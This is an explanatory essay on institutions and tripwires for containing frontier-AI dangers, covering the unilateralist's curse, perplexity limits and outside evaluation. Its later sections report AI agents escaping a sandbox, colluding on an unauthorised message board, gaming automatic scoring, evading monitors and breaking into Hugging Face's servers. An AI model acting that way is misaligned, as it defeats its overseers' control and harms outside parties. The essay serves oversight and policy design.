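# Designing institutions that detect AI dangers and stop any one actor from causing a catastrophe

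## What the system must prevent, and why one actor is enough

A containing system is a set of institutions, agreements and technical measures that detects dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) and stops any one actor from causing a catastrophe with it. The actor may be a company, a state or a small group of people. No complete system exists, but parts of one exist in companies' safety policies, outside testing organisations, national laws and draft treaties. People who work on the problem disagree about how the parts should fit together and how much power the system should have.

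The system has to prevent unilateral catastrophic actions, which are steps that one actor can take without others' consent and that could cause vast or irreversible harm to everyone. Other actors can't protect themselves from this harm by being careful, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful, or the most mistaken, of the actors able to take the step. Ordinary safety regulation can tolerate some failures. If one airline neglects its maintenance, for example, the passengers of other airlines still land safely.

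### How companies build frontier models, and how fast the models improve

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, developers feed it text, images and computer code, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. In later rounds, they reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. Training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, and the processing power involved is known as compute. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it afterwards.

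Training an AI model is hard to hide because it needs large buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that only a few firms can make. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than the training took and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A containment system therefore has many more ways to intervene before the weights exist, or while they are only on one company's servers, than after they have spread.

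Few organisations can pay for training at this scale. The leading frontier developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. But the number of developers able to reach a given level of capability tends to grow. AI Safety Fundamentals, an educational programme, describes how this happened with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020. About a year later, researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size, and half a year after that roughly six developers had done so, including some in South Korea and Israel. Some researchers thought the Chinese models performed much worse despite their size. Still, several companies may before long have a capability that only one has today.

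The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which evaluators expect a model to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure after timing skilled people on software and research tasks, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months as of November 2026, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours, more than half a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

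How far the number can be trusted depends on how it is used. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks also matters, and METR's are mostly ones where a machine can check the answer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and that its staff judged none of the results good enough to use.

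The author and investor Ramez Naam raises a sharper challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as the length of job a company can hand over without supervision, but a weaker reason to worry less about danger. Someone breaking into a computer network can see whether the attempt worked and try again, so this kind of attack resembles METR's checkable tasks more than an employee's ordinary week. Naam's doubts carry more weight for work such as deciding which research directions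 are worth pursuing.

### Kinds of unilateral catastrophic action

The kind of catastrophe that worries many AI researchers most requires no bad intent. A developer trains or deploys a system it wrongly believes it can control. AI Safety Fundamentals describes some researchers' fear that a single organisation will deploy a highly capable AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that humanity will permanently lose its power to steer events. This could happen before a public launch, because companies use new models internally first. The danger is greatest if developers learn how to build such a system long before they learn how to build it safely, which is a common pattern in other industries.

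Releasing dangerous weights differs from running a model because nobody can recall the file, and everyone who downloads it decides how to use it. Harm can follow even if the developer does nothing harmful with the model and sincerely thinks that open access does good. Theft has the same effect as release, so weak security at one company can undo the restraint of all the others.

When someone uses a model to build weapons or carry out a cyberattack, the user takes the decisive step, not the developer. A group that wants to spread a disease or disable a power grid may lack only the expertise, and a capable model could supply it. The group needs either the model's weights or an account whose safeguards it can get around.

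AI could also help someone seize power. Rulers and would-be rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and technicians who could refuse. A company or government leader whose AI systems do that work needs fewer willing people. This makes a containing system harder to design, because an institution strong enough to stop everyone else would be tempting to capture.

Finally, a state may strike a rival first. It might use an AI advantage to disarm the rival or, lacking one, attack the rival's data centres for fear of what they will soon produce. Either attack could start a war between nuclear powers. A badly designed containing system could provoke such a strike if one state reads another's lead as a threat and sees no other way of stopping it.

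Better information helps a developer who has misjudged a model, but it does little to stop a group that wants to cause harm, or a government that understands the risk and accepts it in order to win. A system that only informs people would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in general terms how one actor could become able to harm everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. In Bostrom's main thought experiment, physicists of the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass,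 a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have had to tell colleagues the secret in order to persuade them to keep quiet. In fact a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

The hypothesis itself is more exact than the picture. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Three features make up the default condition:

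1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot reliably watch and intercept individuals or small groups well enough to make a forbidden act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
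3. Diverse motivations. Many actors follow money, power or status to a substantial degree, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Frontier AI fits this scheme unevenly. As long as only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, policing is far easier than with glass and batteries, because inspectors would need to visit only some data centres rather than every kitchen. Bostrom's remedies for the harder version of the problem include worldwide surveillance, which could obviously be abused. The lack of global governance is the bigger obstacle for AI, because the companies work in rival states that regard it as a matter of national security. Ordinary self-interest is enough to make the third feature dangerous, even without fanatics. One of Bostrom's examples is an economically attractive process with disastrous side effects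 for the world.

Past successes in restraining dangerous technologies suggest that the world may be more governable than this, but they had advantages that limit them as precedents. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki, but treaties on these weapons work partly because the materials needed to build them are scarce. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which splices genes from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled guidelines. However, the microbiologists were one professional community with no arms race between them.

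In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) offers a different reason for optimism, based more on technology than on government. He sets out a "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. If that is right, the case for drastic new controls is much weaker. Nielsen also points out that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on more than physics. For instance, whether a microbe starts a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters. Defences could therefore make a dangerous world safer without policing anybody.

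Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science can continue forever, and does not claim to have shown that the world is friendly. He argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that easy catastrophes are impossible, because chance events cover only a tiny part of what is possible, while people who understand a subject can search directly for the dangerous part. AI that speeds up research would speed up that search too.

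The two hypotheses could also both be true, because Nielsen's is about extinction and Bostrom's sets a much lower bar for catastrophe. Civilisation could be very unlikely to end but quite likely to lose a sixth of its people. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The case for a system to contain AI dangers can rest on a weaker claim than either hypothesis. Such a system is worth building if some AI steps within one actor's reach carry a substantial chance of disaster, and if the risk it removes outweighs its drawbacks.

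### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous step is too likely to be taken even if everyone able to take it cares only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that the more actors can each take a step alone, the more likely it is that someone who misjudges it will take it. One of their examples is the grazier Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, so the most optimistic person's judgment decided the outcome.

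In their model, an action has a true value to the world, *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, *p* is the chance that a single actor wrongly estimates it to be positive. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time, so each actor gets the decision right 84% of the time. But the chance that five actors all get it right is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. In the other 58% of cases, at least one of them goes ahead.

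| Actors able to act alone | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

These numbers depend on the size of the harm relative to the typical error. If the action is twice as harmful and the actors judge it just as precisely, the figure for five actors drops from 58% to 11%. If their errors double as well, it returns to 58%. The curse is therefore worst where the evidence is poor and sensible people disagree, and the safety of a new kind of AI system is a fair example.

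Real developers also want to win, and AI Safety Fundamentals lists the pressures on them: the first to deploy may collect most of the gains, a developer bears only a small part of the risk it imposes on the world, and each may cut corners because it expects the others to. If each actor in the model adds a private gain of half a unit to its estimate, the chance that a single actor goes ahead rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does rises from 58% to 84%.

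The assumption of independent errors, by contrast, overstates the chance that somebody goes ahead, and it is clearly too strong for AI. Frontier developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If half the variance of the error is common to all five, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. If all five rely on the same estimate, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor. This is little comfort, because a blind spot in the common evidence misleads everyone at once. Pooling separate estimates reduces the risk far more. If five actors make their own estimates and then act on the average, the errors partly cancel, and the chance of a wrong decision is only a little over 1%. Institutions should therefore have assessors work independently and then share what they find, rather than have everyone run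 the same test.

Some critics think the unilateralist's curse is overstated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong essay, rejects the idea that it affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree about ideal reasoners. An actor who knows that others have held back should take that as evidence against acting and require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In one version of their model, the right threshold for that estimate is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. A system meant to prevent catastrophe can't rely on this correction, because every actor would have to know roughly how many others there are, make the correction honestly, and keep making it with a fortune at stake.

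The title of a second essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, states another objection. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the strongest case for it themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Dissidents and inventors have often been right when the institutions around them were wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures, which may be true, but they give no count. It seems more useful to ask what happens when the lone actor is wrong. A society can recover from a bad leak or a failed invention. We can learn little from past mavericks about actions from which it could not recover, and a containing system should cover only that narrow class of actions and leave the rest of AI research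 alone.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem by the same arithmetic. If any one party can veto an action, the most pessimistic judgement decides the outcome, and good actions are blocked too often. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Voting rules that require less than unanimity are one way to balance the risk of blocking good actions against the risk of allowing harmful ones.

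### Detecting, coordinating and blocking

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave an earlier statement of the aim in the book *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if necessary, close down powerful technologies. This definition leaves open who holds that ability, which is much of the difficulty when several companies and at least two rival great powers are at the frontier.

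A containing system needs to detect dangers, coordinate the actors who could cause them, and block any who go ahead regardless. Detection improves the actors' estimates. In the worked case, halving the typical error cuts the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead from 58% to 11%. Coordination replaces five separate decisions with a joint one, and it eases the fear of losing a race, which evidence about safety cannot do. Blocking is for the actor who has seen the evidence, declined the agreement and started anyway. If a block stops nine attempts in ten, the 58% falls to about 8% even if nobody's judgement changes. The real percentages are unknown, and a block that works against a company may fail against a state.

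All of this has to happen quickly. The microbiologists of 1974 took seven or eight months to get from their moratorium to agreed guidelines, which is fast for an international question. At the current rate measured by METR, the time horizon of the best models doubles twice in that time. If a procedure took a year, the best models at the end would have a time horizon ten times as long as those at the start.

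AI progress may speed up further through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Naam's data are evidence against a date that early. But designers who wait for the disagreement to be settled may learn the answer too late to use it, so it is sensible to build for the faster case.

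The system's functions allow different amounts of time to act. Assessors can track growing capabilities over weeks if they already have access when the growth begins. Rival companies or states that need months to negotiate a pause must do most of the negotiating in advance. A block on releasing model weights is useful only if it is in place before the release, because copies can spread worldwide within hours.

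## Choosing the danger signs that trigger action

A tripwire is a measurable sign that triggers a response, with both agreed in advance. For instance, a company might commit to stop training a model once the model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and to resume only after outside assessors approve the company's security. Agreeing early helps because nobody yet knows whose project the rule will stop. Once a developer has spent billions of dollars on a model, people inside the company have strong reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

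A good tripwire gives a reading early enough for people to act. Danger is greater when the reading is beyond the limit, and developers can't easily change the reading without changing the danger. Everyone concerned knows what must happen at the limit and who must do it. These properties are hard to combine, because early signs, such as the size of a data centre, are only loosely connected to harm, and the closely connected ones, such as an AI system attacking a hospital's network, come late.

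How early a sign must come depends on how fast models improve and how long the response takes. Suppose models become dangerous in some respect once their time horizon reaches a certain length, and the response takes six months. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the horizon grows a little over threefold in six months, so the tripwire must be set below a third of the dangerous level. If the horizon doubled twice as often, the tripwire would have to be set at a tenth. Nobody knows the dangerous level that precisely, so designers must either accept some false alarms or prepare a faster response.

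### Compute, capability tests and misconduct

Training compute is the easiest danger sign to measure early. Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, and outsiders can estimate the number from the chips and electricity involved. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

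Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to such efficiency gains. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster. A developer could therefore stay under a fixed compute limit for years while its models became far more dangerous. A compute threshold works better for picking out projects that need closer examination, and regulators would have to lower it as algorithms improve.

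Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the danger more directly. Testers check, for example, whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or find and exploit flaws in real software. But tests become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this happened to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, and no model can honestly score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Near the maximum score, a slightly better model and a vastly better one get almost the same result. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a critic who noted that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to this point, and that the company had little other evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

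Low scores can mislead too. A test shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of the model, so a developer that tries less hard will find less. The tests also come after much of the training, when someone could already steal the weights.

Developers can act on a model's observed misconduct without a theory connecting a score to a danger, because what people fear has already happened on a small scale. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The company says the pause significantly set it back against competitors. This is one of the few cases in which a danger sign has stopped a frontier developer's work, though the pause came only after containment had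 failed.

Misconduct can trigger action only if somebody notices it. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A rule triggered by the number of incidents also rewards a developer for looking less closely. Designers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of monitoring and treating any fall below it as a separate trigger.

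### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

General capability is another candidate, since many dangerous skills improve together as models get better. OpenAI favours measuring it by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. If a sample contains *N* tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at position *i*, then:

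perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Cross-entropy loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Developers call it pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it with rewards. They measure it on text held out of the training data.

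Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that the intelligence in modern AI comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques merely harness it. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity also has no ceiling like MMLU's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete.

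Pachocki also released scores for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of text.

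On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the measure in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is that developers should agree on evolving limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety, security and alignment methods improve, and as people's own abilities grow.

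Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, though rivals may not accept them.

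The proposal contains no number for the first limit. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and that they leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but the tripwire is clearly unfinished.

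Monitorability is a sensible first criterion, because a developer that can't follow what its models are doing can't rely on any sign that involves watching them. Perplexity is a poor guide to when a developer will lose that ability. Pachocki himself lists its detachment from evaluations that people can act on as a difficulty, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity score.

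### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

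Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures:

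| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

The second objection is that a developer can raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Kaplan thinks this would take almost no effort, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. In an extreme case, if a model gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, a single Z in the sample makes its perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting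 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think competent auditors with access to the training code and data would catch such a crude trick. They are less sure about a company that changes its training objective or the way it divides text into tokens, because it might have honest reasons to do either.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. A model rewarded for results may learn to exploit flaws in how its trainers award those rewards. Anthropic has thousands of training environments of this kind and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. 极客慢生活 also cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later deceived people and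 evaded monitoring in situations outside their training.

The table is good evidence that a loss limit would have missed much of the progress before 2026. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's data, in which GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's perplexity after almost three years. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a loss limit would now slow important progress.

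In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity cap would slow AI progress. Ivanov fitted a statistical model to data on 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. A cap would therefore leave about 52% of the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The figure may not apply to the leading companies' models, and under a real cap developers would presumably work harder on whatever it didn't restrict, so Ivanov treats halving the speed of progress as the most a cap could achieve.

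Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their biggest reservation, apart from gaming, is overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit holds. Companies would keep discovering better training algorithms, and a company that broke the rule or a thief who stole the algorithms could catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit work on such algorithms too.

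Kaplan and Pachocki agree more than their exchange suggests, because Pachocki also asked for other measurements and listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, already includes a threshold based on the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather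 than extra compute or other inputs.

This sign is closely tied to danger because faster research leaves every other institution less time to react, but it is hard to measure. Companies often ask staff how much more productive AI makes them, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how little readers can learn from such a survey when they don't know what the question was or how long people spent answering it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but because of other evidence.

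METR then carried out a much deeper investigation between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff conducted around fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR mainly compared how quickly Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

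Test scores alone can't show what caused an acceleration. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers.

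Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold depends on how one reads these numbers. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. If AI caused 80% of a speed-up from 1 to 1.9, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. But the policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

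Anthropic's own position shifted over the autumn. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a fuller, private version of that report that was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its first filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

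Because the policy included the words "or expect", Anthropic could act on its forecast without first determining whether the noisy evidence about current models showed a doubling, and without withdrawing its August statement. This is an advantage of forward-looking tripwires, since it takes months of scores to establish that progress has accelerated, and by then the faster progress has already produced new models.

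The disadvantage is that the developer is the judge of its own expectations. Anthropic decided what it expected and when to announce it, and nobody outside the company could have shown that it should have made the announcement in August. The policy's two conditions, as Cotra gives them, also leave open how likely a doubling must be before it counts as expected. On METR's figures, a rule requiring a one-in-five chance would easily have triggered on current progress, but one requiring better-than-even odds would not. A forward-looking tripwire therefore needs a stated probability and period, and forecasters who don't work for the developer.

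### How thresholds fail

A threshold set at the point of danger triggers action too late. METR criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A threshold at full automation would have missed that earlier speed-up. Even the newer early warning threshold left little time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Almost four months passed before the company's declaration, long enough for the best models' time horizon to double at the current rate.

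Companies can also move a threshold without appearing to. A limit of "twice the normal rate" depends on what counts as normal. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, so a baseline from before that date would make today's progress look much faster than Anthropic's baseline does. Too recent a baseline is more dangerous. If a company treated the pace of 2026 as normal, progress would have to reach almost four times the pre-April 2024 rate before the alarm went off. OpenAI's evolving limits carry a similar risk, because a developer under commercial pressure could loosen them a little at a time. A written baseline, a public record of every change, and a delay before any loosening takes effect would make it harder to move a threshold unnoticed.

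A tripwire can also detect a danger but achieve nothing because nobody has prepared a response. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can stop when it chooses to, but its November proposal does not commit it, or anyone else, to stopping at a particular point. A usable rule would be more specific. It might require a company to stop new frontier training runs within 14 days if independent forecasters see at least a one-in-five chance of AI doubling the pace of the company's research within six months, and to get a named outside body's agreement before resuming. People can debate the exact numbers before the tripwire is triggered.

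## Getting evidence from inside AI companies

A tripwire protects outsiders only if someone other than the developer can check whether it has been triggered. Nearly all the evidence about a frontier model, including test results, records of what the model did during training and logs of security alerts, is on its developer's servers. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release, when the developer's staff may already have used it for months.

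Some of the worst dangers can arise in those months. A model might, for example, start running inside the company without permission or tamper with its successor, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Tests of the finished model also reveal nothing about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

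Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took over a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions, making more than 15,000 edits. The public learned of this from independent researchers, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly known for months (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

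### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on practice targets, without internet access. Many of their tasks were impossible, and the agents began looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

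OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A test before release would therefore not have covered it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for other agents |
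| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage caused by the agents, unaware of what the messages mean |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents |
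| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

The victim noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI's alert came eight days after it happened. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then studied the incident and improved its monitoring.

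OpenAI could have had an earlier warning without new technology. If the team that noticed the messages in late May had got the right people to act on them, the company would have had about six weeks to respond. An outsider who checked which activities the monitors covered could also have found the gap before any agent exploited it. OpenAI now requires that reasoning be monitored in all training and evaluation runs where models this capable use tools, and it is writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern.

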